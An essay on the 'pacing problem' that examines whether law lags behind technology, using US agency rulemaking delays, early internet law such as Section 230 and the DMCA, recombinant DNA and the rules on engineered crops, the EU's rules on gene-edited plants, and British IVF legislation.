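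The Federal Trade Commission is the clearest example. In 1975 Congress required it to hold hearings for its consumer protection rules, with cross-examination on disputed facts, followed by reports from staff and the hearing officer and another round of comments. Congress added further steps in 1980. Jeffrey Lubbers (2015), in *It's Time to Remove the "Mossified" Procedures for FTC Rulemaking*, found that ten rules from before the change took an average of 2.94 years, while seven under the new procedure took 5.57. The commission also worked on six others for an average of more than eight years without ever issuing them. When Lubbers wrote, it had not begun a new rule under this procedure since 1980, apart from one offshoot of an older rule, so there were almost no rules begun in those 35 years to time.

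Over the same decades, Congress sometimes ordered the commission to write a particular rule and exempted it from the extra steps. Nine such rules took between 64 and 375 days. One, on children's privacy online, took 190 days, and another, on contact lenses, took 149 even though it drew more than 7,000 comments. The same agency could therefore be very quick, but these rules also had Congress's explicit backing, so the comparison does not show how much of the speed came from skipping the extra steps.

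### Why agencies delay

According to *The Slow Pace of Rulemaking* (2016), a post on the environmental law blog Legal Planet, there appeared to be no hard evidence on how much each cause of delay contributes, because most of them operate out of public view. Other parts of the government may object to a rule. The Pentagon, for example, owns some of the country's worst hazardous waste sites and resists rules that would make cleaning them up more expensive. Other delays come from how agencies manage their work. Officials at Interior told the Yackees that drafts could sit for months or years in the department's legal office, where lawyers put lawsuits first. Mills (2019), in *Organizational Process, Rulemaking Pace, and the Shadow of Judicial Review*, found that agencies finish major rules sooner when they closely involve a wider range of staff.

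Delay can also be deliberate. Rachel Potter (2017), in *Slow-Rolling, Fast-Tracking, and the Pace of Bureaucratic Decisions in Rulemaking*, followed more than 11,000 rules from 150 federal bureaus. She argues that agencies hurry to finalize rules when Congress, the president and the courts are likely to be friendly, and otherwise stall in the hope of a better moment. She found that delay varies with the political climate, which it should not do if it reflected only the effort a rule needs. Agencies also tend to finish more rules than usual in a president's last three months. In *The Strategic Calculus of Bureaucratic Delay*, Potter describes timing as one of several tools that officials use to resist political pressure. Procedures can still contribute to delay, since a long procedure gives agencies more opportunities to stall.

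The wording of a statute also affects how quickly agencies act. Haeder and Yackee (2022), in *Handmaidens of the Legislature?*, matched nearly 350 statutes from four decades to the thousands of rules that followed. Agencies tended to act quickly when a statute expressly told them to issue a rule. When it left them broad discretion, timing depended more on their own concerns, and some took years or never acted. Because the study includes statutes that agencies ignored, it avoids part of the selection problem, but it cannot rule out that Congress gives firm orders mainly on subjects where agencies are ready to act. Jacob Gersen and Anne Joseph O'Connell found in *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) that statutory deadlines speed agencies up only modestly.

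The Obama administration showed that rulemaking can move quickly when a president makes it a priority. Between the end of 2010 and the end of 2012, it completed 61 major rules under two new laws, the Affordable Care Act on health insurance and the Dodd-Frank Act on finance. Cato's researchers, who counted the rules, add that hurried rules tend to come with worse analysis. Pierce cites an even faster response during the 2008 financial crisis, when the Treasury and the Federal Reserve found and used old statutory powers that required no rulemaking procedure and allowed no court review.

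### The time before an agency can act

All these measures start after a legislature has given an agency its powers, and the longest delays may come earlier. Pierce's favourite example of quick regulation shows this, though he does not use it to make this point. In 1852 Congress created a board to stop steamboat boilers from exploding. No court could review the board's decisions, and it cut explosions by 80% within five years. Pierce contrasts it with the modern car safety agency, which took almost 20 years to make a rule on a single hazard. But steamboats had carried paying passengers since 1807, and an 1838 safety act had been too weak to do much good, so Congress took 45 years to pass a law that worked.

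Legislatures can also move quickly. Congress left the Delaney Clause unchanged for 38 years, yet it passed the USA PATRIOT Act, a long and complicated statute on surveillance and terrorism, 45 days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The European Union's institutions took more than four years, from January 2012 to April 2016, to turn the proposal for a General Data Protection Regulation into law, and gave firms two more years to comply. In 2021 the same institutions agreed on a regulation for digital Covid certificates in three months. These hand-picked extremes don't show how long the average law takes, but they do show that neither legislature has a fixed speed.

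An agency cannot remove some of the delay in rulemaking without a change in the law. Taking comments, answering them and preparing for a lawsuit probably add several months to an ordinary rule and several years to a technically difficult one. The Interior figures suggest that this minimum rose in the 1970s, and the FTC's experience shows that Congress can raise it so far that an agency stops trying to make rules. These procedures can make the law a few years late, but they cannot account for lags of several decades, which happened mostly because legislators did not act and officials did not use the power they had. They may have had good reasons to wait, but waiting was largely their choice.

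## Did the law lag behind the early internet?

Congress passed its first law on electronic mail in 1986, about nine years before the internet became a mass market, and its first law on the internet itself in 1996, about a year after it did. The early internet is therefore hard to reconcile with the view that law always arrives late, though the quality of those laws is a separate question.

| | Year | Event |
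|---|---|---|
| First working demonstration | 1969 | Two Californian research centres exchange a message over ARPANET, the internet's military-funded ancestor |
| First wide commercial use | 1995 | Amazon and eBay open |
| First legal response of any kind | 1986 | Electronic Communications Privacy Act |
| First binding tailored law | 1996 | Communications Decency Act |

The last row is debatable, because the 1986 act was binding and Congress wrote parts of it for e-mail. The law appears 27 years late in the first row, but for most of that time the network served universities and the armed forces. The National Science Foundation, which paid for the main long-distance lines in the United States, kept most commercial traffic off them. Congress loosened that restriction in 1992, and the foundation retired the lines in April 1995. Public rules therefore helped decide when the commercial internet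 began. This fits Jasanoff's view that law shapes a technology before anyone complains that the law lags behind it.

### The 180-day rule

The federal wiretapping law of 1968 protected conversations that someone could overhear, which left e-mail in doubt. The 1986 act extended protection to electronic messages, both on their way and in storage. (In the same month Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, on hacking.)

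Congress required the police to get a warrant to read a message that a provider had stored for 180 days or less, which meant persuading a judge that there was probable cause to expect evidence of a crime. For an older message, they could use a subpoena, which often needs no judge's approval, or a court order that required less proof than a warrant. If they used a subpoena or court order, they had to notify the account holder, but they could often delay the notice for months.

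This made some sense in 1986. Storage was expensive, and people usually downloaded their mail to their own computers. A message that had sat on a provider's machine for six months looked abandoned, or at least more like a business record than a private letter. Storage later became cheap, and in 2004 Google launched Gmail with a gigabyte of free space and encouraged users to keep everything. Many people began leaving years of correspondence with a provider, and the law gave the oldest of it the least protection, even though a paper letter in a desk drawer does not lose protection with age.

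In 2010 a federal appeals court ruled in *United States v. Warshak* that people reasonably expect their e-mail to be private even when a company stores it, and that the act was unconstitutional where it let the government read e-mail without a warrant. Investigators had obtained about 27,000 e-mails without a warrant from the provider of Steven Warshak, who sold herbal supplements. The court still allowed the evidence because the investigators had relied on the act in good faith.

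That court's rulings bind only four states, and the Supreme Court has not decided the question for e-mail. But the largest providers began to insist on warrants everywhere, and in 2013 a Justice Department official told Congress there was no principled reason for the 180-day rule. The House of Representatives voted 419 to 0 in 2016 to require a warrant for messages of any age, and passed the bill again in 2017. The Senate passed neither version, and the rule was still in the statute in 2025. It now has almost no practical effect, but outside those four states this depends partly on company policy and the Justice Department's restraint.

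The 1986 act was early, and the part that aged badly was the 180-day cutoff, which depended on the price of storage. A simple rule requiring a warrant for private messages would not have needed fixing. It is also hard to blame slow procedure for the cutoff's survival, since the House voted unanimously to remove it.

### A ban that came too soon

The Communications Decency Act, which became law in February 1996, made it a crime to display indecent material online where people under 18 could see it, unless the site took steps such as checking for a credit card. The law followed a panic of the kind Dickinson describes. In the summer of 1995, *Time* magazine ran a cover story on "cyberporn" that relied on a student's study, which other researchers quickly discredited.

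A federal judge blocked part of the ban within a week of its signing, and in June 1997 the Supreme Court struck down the indecency provisions in *Reno v. ACLU*. The Court held that they were vague, that they suppressed much speech that adults had a right to read, and that most sites had no affordable way to check a visitor's age. It noted that Congress had held no hearings on the provisions that became law. In *How Law Made Silicon Valley* (2014), the law professor Anupam Chander points out that the ban covered text as well as pictures, so a site that let users post would have had to read every message.

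This is the best case so far for Dickinson's claim that lawmakers rush. Congress legislated about a year after the internet became a mass market, and the rule lasted 16 months. However, some of the rule's trouble was its timing. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that makes pornographic sites check visitors' ages. That law is much narrower than the 1996 ban, but age checks had also become cheaper and more common since 1996.

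### How Section 230 assigns liability

The surviving part of the 1996 act was Section 230, a short passage about who is responsible for what users post. Under existing law, a newspaper could be liable for a defamatory letter it printed, while a bookshop was liable only if it knew a book was defamatory and kept selling it. In 1991 a federal court in New York treated the online service CompuServe like a bookshop because the company did not review what appeared there. In May 1995 a New York state court treated a rival, Prodigy, like a newspaper because Prodigy had advertised its control over content. Together, the rulings gave companies a reason not to look at what their users wrote.

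Stratton Oakmont, an investment firm, sued Prodigy for $200 million over posts accusing the firm of fraud. It dropped the suit in return for an apology, and its founders later pleaded guilty to fraud. The online industry asked Congress for help, and Section 230 became law less than nine months after the Prodigy ruling.

1. The defendant must provide or use an online service. Almost any website qualifies.
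2. The claim must treat the defendant as the publisher of the material, for example by blaming it for carrying a post or failing to remove it.
3. Somebody else must have supplied the material. A site that helped create the unlawful content is not protected.

If all three conditions hold, the claim fails, and the injured person can sue only whoever wrote the post. A separate clause protects sites that remove material in good faith, so moderation no longer carries the risk it did for Prodigy. The section does not cover federal crimes or intellectual property, and Congress added an exception for some sex-trafficking claims in 2018.

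The statute did not say clearly whether a site was still liable once somebody had complained, as a bookshop would be. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court decided that it was not. An unknown person had posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing, with Kenneth Zeran's telephone number on them, and Zeran received many threats. The court reasoned that if a complaint created liability, services would delete whatever anyone complained about, true or not. Other courts followed the decision.

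Section 230 was hard on some victims. Chander describes a suit against a dating site where a stranger had posted a false profile of the actress Christianne Carafano, with her home address. The court called the consequences "utterly deplorable" but ruled for the site. Chander also cites a study that found Section 230 failed as a defence about a third of the time, and that a successful defence often took a year.

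Congress passed Section 230 quickly, and it chose to regulate less by removing liability that judges had begun to impose. It is less clear whether existing law would have coped without the statute. In 1999, New York's highest court held, without relying on Section 230, that Prodigy was not the publisher of e-mails that an impostor had sent through its service. Judges were therefore correcting their own mistakes, but the correction took more than four years and settled the matter in only one state.

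### Notice and takedown

Because Section 230 excluded intellectual property, copyright remained a threat to online services. A federal court had ruled in 1993 that the operator of a bulletin board infringed copyright when users uploaded pictures from *Playboy*, even if he did not know about them. At today's rates, damages start at $200 per work if the infringer had no reason to know the use was infringing, and rise to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. A site whose users posted 10,000 songs could owe between $2 million and $1.5 billion. Another court was more lenient in 1995, but that year a White House task force said it would be "premature" to reduce online services' liability.

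Copyright owners and internet companies bargained until 1998, when Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. One part bans tools for breaking digital locks, with exemptions that officials review every three years. Another limits the copyright liability of four kinds of service, including hosts and search engines. To qualify, a host must register an agent to receive complaints, have a policy of removing repeat infringers, and not profit directly from infringement that it could control. It must also follow a set procedure when a copyright owner complains, and act if it learns of infringement without a complaint.

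1. The owner sends a notice that identifies the work and the copy.
2. The host promptly removes the copy and tells the user.
3. The user may send a counter-notice, stating under penalty of perjury that the removal was a mistake and accepting that a court can hear the dispute.
4. The host puts the material back after 10 to 14 business days, unless the owner has sued the user by then.

A host that follows these steps is not liable to either of them. Suppose a restaurant review falsely accuses the cook of poisoning customers and includes a photograph that the reviewer copied without permission. Section 230 lets the site ignore the cook's complaint, but if the photographer complains, the site must remove the picture or lose its protection from copyright liability.

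Critics say that hosts remove too much because they lose little by deleting lawful material. Copyright owners complain that they must send notice after notice for the same song. The procedure came five years after the *Playboy* ruling, making it the latest of the liability rules, but it came before YouTube and Facebook. Chander treats it as essential to both hosting and search businesses.

The act did fail to account for the next big technology, Napster, which appeared only months later, in 1999, and let people copy songs directly from one another's computers. The procedure works only if a host holds the file and can delete it, and Napster held no songs. Courts shut it down in 2001 under older copyright doctrines.

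### Choosing not to regulate

In July 1997 the White House published *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. Its first principle was that "the private sector should lead", and its second that governments should avoid undue restrictions. It also called for a review of existing laws that might hinder electronic commerce. The framework was not binding, but Chander shows that it matched much of what Congress then did. The Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998 barred special taxes on internet access. An act of 2000 made electronic signatures valid nationwide and overrode efforts in states such as Utah to require a particular signature technology.

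The administration had considered the subject, published its reasons and decided to wait, so this was not lag. But the case for waiting depends on somebody returning to the question later, and in privacy law that mostly did not happen. In October 1995 the Commerce Department proposed that companies voluntarily tell users what they collected and ask for consent, and that the government make the scheme compulsory if companies did not do so. Thirty years later Congress had still not passed a general privacy law.

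Congress did pass an online privacy law for children in 1998. Sites aimed at children under 13 must get a parent's consent before collecting a child's personal information, but general sites need consent only if they actually know a user is under 13. Most general sites banned younger children, and children lied about their age to join. *Consumer Reports* estimated in 2011 that nearly 7.5 million children under 13 were using Facebook.

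In *Future-Proofing Law*, Chander (2017) quotes the legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain's warning that putting off regulation assumes most problems "can be solved later or by others". American privacy policy began as a deliberate choice, but over the years it became hard to tell from neglect.

### Did the law make Silicon Valley?

Chander argues in a 2014 article that American law did more than keep up with the early internet. In his account, Congress, the courts and the White House together built a rough industrial policy for internet firms by reducing their liability and leaving their use of personal data mostly alone. Europe, Japan and South Korea did not do this, and their firms fell behind.

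His examples are good ones:

- In 2010 an American appeals court largely sided with eBay when the jeweller Tiffany sued it over counterfeits. A year later, in a similar suit by L'Oréal, the European Court of Justice held that eBay could lose its protection if a diligent business would have realised that the offers were unlawful.
- South Korea's Supreme Court ruled in 2009 that web portals must remove plainly defamatory posts even if the victim has not asked them to.
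- Japanese copyright law allowed only a fixed list of exceptions, and copying pages for a search engine was not on it until an amendment took effect in 2010. A Google employee wrote that Google and Yahoo kept their search servers outside the country.
- Japanese police arrested the programmer Isamu Kaneko in 2004 because people used his file-sharing program to infringe copyright. The Supreme Court cleared him in 2011.

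The European Union's 1995 privacy directive required a person's "unambiguous" consent before a company processed data about them. In 2006 Facebook introduced its News Feed, which showed users' activity to their friends without asking for consent. Americans protested, but no agency acted, and Chander doubts that a European firm could have done what Facebook did. He also gives an example in which American law was stricter. In 1988, after a newspaper obtained a Supreme Court nominee's video rental records, Congress banned rental shops from disclosing such records. In 2011 Netflix let customers share their viewing on Facebook in all 45 countries where it operated except the United States.

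Chander's argument is weakest on timing. The eBay and South Korean rulings came more than a decade after Google's founding and at least five years after Facebook's, so they cannot explain how those firms got ahead. The 1995 directive and the Japanese copyright rules are better evidence because they were in force when the competition began. Chander also struggles to explain local firms that did well under strict law. He suggests that they could shelter behind established American companies, but South Korea's social network Cyworld started in 1999, five years before Facebook. His comparison also leaves out China, where companies such as Tencent grew very large under far stricter control of speech, partly because the government kept foreign rivals out.

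*The Legal and Institutional Foundations of Silicon Valley's Technological Innovation* (Stone 2021) reviews research that points to two other explanations, business culture and close ties with universities. Chander replies that such factors explain why California beat other American states rather than why America beat other countries. That reply does not address the size of the American market or the depth of its venture capital. *Law Proofing the Future* cites a 2024 article by Anu Bradford, a law professor who calls the trade-off between regulation and innovation a "false choice". She blames Europe's weaker position on its fragmented market, scarce capital and harsh bankruptcy laws.

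Chander's stronger claim, that law made Silicon Valley, is therefore unproven, although American law probably helped. Others still make the argument. An April 2026 column in *The Economist*, quoted on Techdirt's *algorithms* page, blamed Europe's dependence on American technology largely on decades of over-regulation. Chander concedes that the American approach harmed users, who lost privacy and suffered injuries for which they could not sue the platform.

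His dates are more relevant to the pacing problem than his conclusion. The European Union adopted a general privacy law in 1995 and liability rules in 2000. Japan passed its liability law in 2001 and its privacy law in 2003, and South Korea legislated on both subjects between 2001 and 2003. All three had acted within about eight years of 1995. Their laws differed much more in content than in timing, which supports Fairfield's view that law can keep up.

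### Section 230 in late 2026

Section 230 is still in force after 30 years, but it protects companies less than it did. KFI AM 640's *Supreme Court Rules Twitter, Google Not Liable For Extremist Content* (2023) reported that the Supreme Court left the law's limits undefined in May 2023, when it decided cases about extremist videos and posts. Lower courts have since done much of the narrowing. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that Section 230 did not cover TikTok's recommendations because they were its own speech. The suit concerned a ten-year-old girl who died attempting a "challenge" that the app had shown her.

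Many plaintiffs now object to a platform's design rather than to anything a user wrote. They say that building an addictive product is the company's own conduct. A Los Angeles court returned a verdict against Meta and Google for harming a young woman's mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content, not to the platforms. MediaPost's *Meta To SCOTUS* (2026) reports that Meta asked the Supreme Court in August 2026 to review a similar case from Nevada. The dispute is about the second and third conditions of Section 230, and it is difficult because an endless feed can addict people only if it has content.

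On 10 August 2026 the federal appeals court for the western states ruled that Section 230 is a defence against liability but does not make a company immune from being sued. If a trial judge rejects the defence, the company usually cannot appeal until the case is over. About 2,400 addiction suits could therefore go ahead. However, the court did not decide whether Section 230 covers them (Stanciuc, 2026, *The court refused the one question Meta needed answered*).

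In *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Cope (2026) expects smaller sites to delete lawful posts rather than pay for long lawsuits. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) argues that early dismissal was the whole point of Section 230. Both oppose weakening the law, and they are right that the cost of a lawsuit can matter more than its result. But a site can still ask the trial judge to dismiss a case at the start, so the Ninth Circuit's ruling hurts only sites that lose at that stage.

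Congress has talked about Section 230 for years without agreeing on a replacement. In February 2026 Senator Dick Durbin held an event calling for the law to be given an expiry date. Legislators have found it easier to add duties alongside it. A 2025 act requires platforms to remove, within 48 hours of a valid request, intimate images posted without the subject's consent. Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel* describes a 2026 clash between bills on addictive design and chatbots, which a Senate committee had approved, and a House package that several senators called "toothless". *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation* (Mollenkamp, 2026) reports that in mid-November senators still hoped to attach online safety measures to the annual defence bill.

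## Did the law lag behind biotechnology?

The scientists who developed recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, asked for limits on their own work, and the United States had rules by 1976. The first medicine made with the technique came in 1982. In Britain, by contrast, Parliament did not pass a statute on IVF until 12 years after the first IVF birth. In both fields, governments found it harder to update the rules than to write them.

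### A pause, then guidelines

In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. He postponed the experiment after colleagues worried that the bacterium might escape and spread cancer. Two years later Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer showed that *E. coli* copied a recombinant molecule along with its own DNA, which put the technique within reach of many laboratories.

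In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. As far as anyone knows, everybody complied.

About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how to resume the research. They agreed that most work could go ahead if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned this into guidelines in June 1976. These combined physical containment, from an ordinary laboratory (P1) to one with airlocks and sealed cabinets (P4), with biological containment, the use of bacteria too weak to live outside the laboratory.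 In the middle grade of weakened strain, no more than one bacterium in 100 million was supposed to survive. To clone random fragments of human DNA, a scientist needed either a P4 laboratory with that strain or a P3 laboratory with an even weaker one. The guidelines banned some experiments, including any release of engineered organisms into the environment.

The NIH director could change the guidelines without Congress, by publishing a proposal and taking comments. Evidence for relaxing them soon emerged. In 1977 specialists in gut infections concluded that the usual laboratory strain of *E. coli* could not easily become an epidemic germ. The same year, biologists discovered that animal genes contain interruptions that bacteria cannot remove, so a bacterium would rarely make a working protein from a stray animal gene. NIH researchers then put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into *E. coli*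 and fed the bacteria to mice, which did not become infected.

NIH relaxed the guidelines at the end of 1978 and several times after that, and by the early 1980s most experiments were exempt. Scientists who wanted lighter rules did much of the judging, which is some reason for suspicion. But nobody has since traced an outbreak of disease to genes cloned in *E. coli*, and in 1982 NIH's advisers rejected a proposal to make the guidelines purely voluntary.

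### Whom the guidelines bound

The guidelines applied to institutions that took NIH money for this research, and those that broke them could lose grants. Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, lost some of his grants after he tried gene therapy on patients in Italy and Israel in 1980 without approval. Private companies could ignore the guidelines, although many said they followed them.

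In the race to make human insulin, the guidelines influenced which method scientists used as well as how fast they went, as Jasanoff's account of law and technology would predict. In September 1978 a Harvard team flew to a British military laboratory to work with human DNA under P4 conditions, the strictest level of containment, but the experiment failed because of contamination. That month Genentech, which Boyer had co-founded, announced that it had already made human insulin in bacteria. It had avoided the strictest containment by building the genes chemically.

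Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills in 1977 and 1978 to extend the NIH guidelines on recombinant DNA research to everyone, but none passed. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard, passed the first binding law in the United States. The city halted the riskier experiments in July 1976 and appointed a board of residents, none of them molecular biologists, to study the issue. In February 1977 it adopted an ordinance that made the NIH guidelines compulsory for anyone working in the city and added some precautions. Britain made notification of recombinant DNA experiments compulsory nationwide in 1978.

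### What Asilomar left out

The organisers at Asilomar limited the agenda to laboratory accidents, setting aside biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes. Senator Edward Kennedy complained soon afterwards that scientists had made public policy in private. Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha go further in their essay on CRISPR, treating the later fights over genetically modified crops as the public reopening questions that the scientists had closed.

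The objection about misuse is hard to answer. Soviet scientists attended the meeting while their government was secretly building a large programme to develop biological weapons, partly with the new genetics. A wider agenda probably would not have changed that, since the Soviet Union ran the programme despite joining the treaty that bans such weapons. The complaint about the public is partly about timing, since public involvement came later. NIH held a public hearing before it issued the guidelines, added members from outside science to its advisory committee in 1978, and later had the committee review proposals for human gene therapy in open meetings. Defenders of the meeting add that 150 people could agree within four days only because they kept to one question. That is probably true, but the narrow focus also meant that nobody at Asilomar had prepared for the deliberate release of engineered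 organisms.

### A law about plant pests

In 1983 NIH approved the first such release, of bacteria modified to protect potato plants from frost. A federal judge stopped the trial the next year because NIH had not properly assessed its environmental effects. The White House responded in 1986 with the Coordinated Framework for the Regulation of Biotechnology, which used existing laws to assign food and medicines to the FDA, pesticides to the EPA, and risks to plants to the Department of Agriculture (USDA), with each agency acting under statutes it already enforced. The Congressional Research Service's *USDA's Regulation of Agricultural Biotechnology* (2026) describes the framework's central principle as regulating products by their characteristics and risks rather than by the process used to make them.

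USDA departed from this principle almost at once. The statutes available to its Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) dated from 1912 and 1957 and concerned plant pests, organisms that injure or infect plants. Corn is not a plant pest, but the most common way to engineer a plant was to carry the new gene into its cells with a bacterium that causes tumours in plants. APHIS ruled in 1987 that a crop made with material from a pest counted as a possible pest. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order re Summary Judgment* (2024) explains that the rule covered most engineered plants for this reason, and that the agency presumed each one a pest risk until its developer proved otherwise.

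A developer with such a plant had three ways to proceed.

1. It could apply for a permit to move the plant between states or grow it outdoors, on conditions that kept it from spreading.
2. For certain lower-risk plants, from 1993, it could simply notify the agency and meet fixed standards.
3. To sell the seed freely, it had to petition for "nonregulated status" with data showing that the plant was unlikely to be a pest. If APHIS agreed, it had to let the plant go, because it had no further power over something that was not a pest.

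This worked fairly well for a decade or two because the trigger caught nearly everything. But the trigger depended on a laboratory method, and researchers developed others, such as firing DNA into plant cells on tiny metal particles, which involved no pest. In 2011 APHIS told the lawn company Scotts that its herbicide-tolerant Kentucky bluegrass, made this way, was outside the rules, although a tough grass that survives weedkiller is a more obvious nuisance than many of the crops the rules covered. In 2016 it said the same of a mushroom that a scientist had edited with CRISPR to brown more slowly. The agency was reviewing some harmless plants and had no say over some that might spread as weeds.

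### Sixteen years to revise a rule

APHIS knew about the problem early. In January 2004 it announced that it would consider regulating engineered plants as possible weeds, using a power over "noxious weeds" that Congress had strengthened in 2000. Modified genes then turned up in ordinary crops in several well-publicised cases, and in 2008 Congress ordered the agency to tighten its controls. The agency proposed a rule that year, received more than 88,000 comments, and withdrew the proposal in 2015. It proposed another rule in January 2017, which drew 203 comments, some warning that it would hinder innovation, and withdrew it that November. Neither attempt would appear in a study that measures only finished rules.

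The third attempt became a final rule in May 2020. It exempted plants with changes that conventional breeding could have produced, and those with a combination of species, trait and biological mechanism that APHIS had already cleared. Developers could decide for themselves whether their plants were exempt. For other plants, APHIS reviewed the new trait instead of the method used to create it, and USDA told the Congressional Research Service that these reviews took about 41 days on average. The Center for Science in the Public Interest, a consumer group, objected that most engineered plants would now escape oversight.

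The rule also dropped the review of plants as weeds, which the agency had called necessary in 2008 and 2017. Farm and environmental groups sued, and on 2 December 2024 the district court struck down the whole rule for future cases. The rule had been fully in force for a little over three years. The court's later *Order re Mootness* records that the groups won on claims that the agency had broken rulemaking law in applying the plant protection statute. According to APHIS's *Court Vacatur of 2020 Biotechnology Regulations*, the agency restarted the older procedures between January and March 2025.

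In late 2026, the United States therefore has essentially the 1987 rule, as amended up to 2005. According to slides APHIS showed in February 2026, developers again need a petition for every new "transformation event", meaning each separate insertion of a gene, even when the agency has already cleared the same product. APHIS is still deciding cases on that basis. In August, USDA deregulated an American chestnut engineered to tolerate blight (Bergeson 2026, *USDA Deregulates American Chestnut Genetically Engineered for Enhanced Blight Tolerance*), and on 9 November APHIS invited comments on a petition for an insect-resistant corn (Bergeson and Hutton 2026, *APHIS Seeks Comment on Petition Seeking Determination of Nonregulated Status for Corn*).

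USDA is trying again in two ways. On 8 June it sent the White House an interim rule, which can take effect before the public comments on it, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *APHIS Sends Biotechnology Efficiency IFR to OMB* (2026). The rule would exempt products that USDA has already cleared, and plants and microbes that the EPA regulates. USDA's *Request for Information on Modified Organisms Subject to the Plant Protection Act* (2026), published in May, raises the larger question of whether to keep separate rules for engineered plants at all. The department says that decades of reviews have revealed no distinct set of risks in these plants, and concedes that its regulations take little account of advances since the late 1980s. A reply on the Weed Science Society of America's website (2026) recommends keeping the separate rules at least until the department has something comparable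 to replace them.

Using existing law let the government act quickly in 1986, but it also meant that every later dispute over what to review had to be argued as one over what counts as a pest. Congress could end this by writing a statute for engineered organisms, but it has left the agencies with the old statutes for 40 years.

### Europe's definition

The European Community, the EU's forerunner, passed laws specific to genetic engineering. Two directives of April 1990 covered the use of engineered organisms in laboratories and their release into the environment, six years before American farmers planted modified crops on a large scale. In 2001, a stricter directive replaced the one on release. It requires a risk assessment and an authorisation before anyone plants or sells a genetically modified organism (GMO). It defines a GMO by how it is made, as an organism altered in a way that does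 not happen naturally through mating or recombination.

Having laws in place early did not lead to quick decisions. The EU approved no new genetically modified crops between 1998 and 2004 because several governments refused to cooperate, and in 2006 a World Trade Organization panel found that the EU had caused undue delay. European farmers still grow only one such crop commercially, an insect-resistant maize, mostly in Spain.

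The 2001 directive exempted mutagenesis, which means changing a plant's own genes without adding foreign ones. Breeders had done this since the mid-twentieth century by exposing seeds to radiation or chemicals and selecting useful mutants. When CRISPR made it possible to change a chosen gene, companies hoped the exemption would cover the new method too. In July 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that it did not. The court reasoned that the directive's preamble limits the exemption to methods with a long safety record, which the new ones lacked. A plant with one deliberate change therefore needs full authorisation, even though plants with thousands of random mutations are exempt.

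The European Commission, which proposes EU laws, is only half right when it explains its reform by saying that science "outpaced" the directive. The legislators of 2001 could not foresee CRISPR, but they did foresee new kinds of mutagenesis, and they wrote the exemption so that new methods would have to prove themselves before qualifying. The court applied this cautious choice, which many European voters still supported. The directive's weakness was that it offered no simple way to exempt a method once it had a safety record.

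That took another statute. Governments asked for a study in 2019, the Commission proposed a regulation in July 2023, and the European Parliament gave its final approval on 17 June 2026. European Parliament's *New genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation in sustainable agriculture* (2026) sets out the two groups into which the new law divides plants made with "new genomic techniques":

- Category 1 plants have a limited number and type of changes that could have come from conventional breeding. After officials verify this, the law treats them as ordinary plants. Plants engineered to tolerate herbicides or to produce insecticides cannot qualify, however small the change.
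- Category 2 plants have larger or more complex changes. They remain GMOs and need a risk assessment and authorisation, although the European Commission's *Implementation Strategy For Regulation (EU) 2026/1388* lists some concessions, such as authorisations that no longer expire after their first renewal.

The regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 but applies only from 17 July 2028. Until then edited plants are still GMOs in EU law. The Commission must first adopt detailed rules on how a breeder proves that a plant belongs in category 1, and it plans to do so early in 2028. If it keeps to that schedule, the reform will apply ten years after the ruling and 16 years after scientists first described CRISPR as an editing tool. Regnault-Roger, Thibier and Pezzotti (2026) point out in *Update on Gene Editing in Agriculture in the EU* that the reform does not cover edited farm animals or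 microorganisms.

Other places moved faster. Argentina adopted a procedure in 2015 under which officials decide case by case whether an edited plant counts as a GMO. England, which inherited the EU directive, passed its own law for "precision-bred" organisms in 2023 and opened the system for plants in November 2025. The 13-year gap between Argentina and the EU on the same technique supports Fairfield's view that law can keep up.

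### IVF in Britain

Louise Brown, the first child conceived by IVF, was born in Oldham in July 1978, when no British law dealt specifically with creating embryos in a laboratory. The government waited until 1982 to appoint a committee, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, which reported in 1984. It recommended an independent authority to license clinics and research, and a ban on keeping an embryo alive in the laboratory for more than 14 days after fertilisation. Around day 14, the cells that will form the body begin to organise, and the embryo can no longer split into twins.

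Parliament took six more years to act on this. In the meantime, the Medical Research Council and the Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists set up a voluntary authority in 1985, which inspected clinics and followed the 14-day limit but could not close a clinic that ignored it. Parliament acted faster on the narrower subject of surrogacy. Early in 1985, newspapers reported that an agency had paid a British woman to bear a child for a foreign couple, and by July Parliament had banned commercial surrogacy agencies.

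The long delay probably saved embryo research. In February 1985 the House of Commons voted 238 to 66 in favour of Enoch Powell's bill to outlaw it, and supporters of research stopped the bill only by using up the time for debate. Scientists and patients spent the next five years making their case. By 1990 doctors could test embryos for some inherited diseases before a pregnancy began, and that April the Commons voted 364 to 193 to permit research. This is a better example of the value of waiting than most, because the 1985 vote shows what early law would have looked like. Patients in the 1980s bore the risk of the delay, since they relied on clinics that no public body had power to inspect.

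The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 created the authority that Warnock had proposed. It set the 14-day limit but left much of the practical detail to the authority's code of practice and licence conditions. It also listed the purposes for which scientists could use embryos, and let ministers add to the list with Parliament's approval. They did so in 2001 to allow stem cell research aimed at treating disease.

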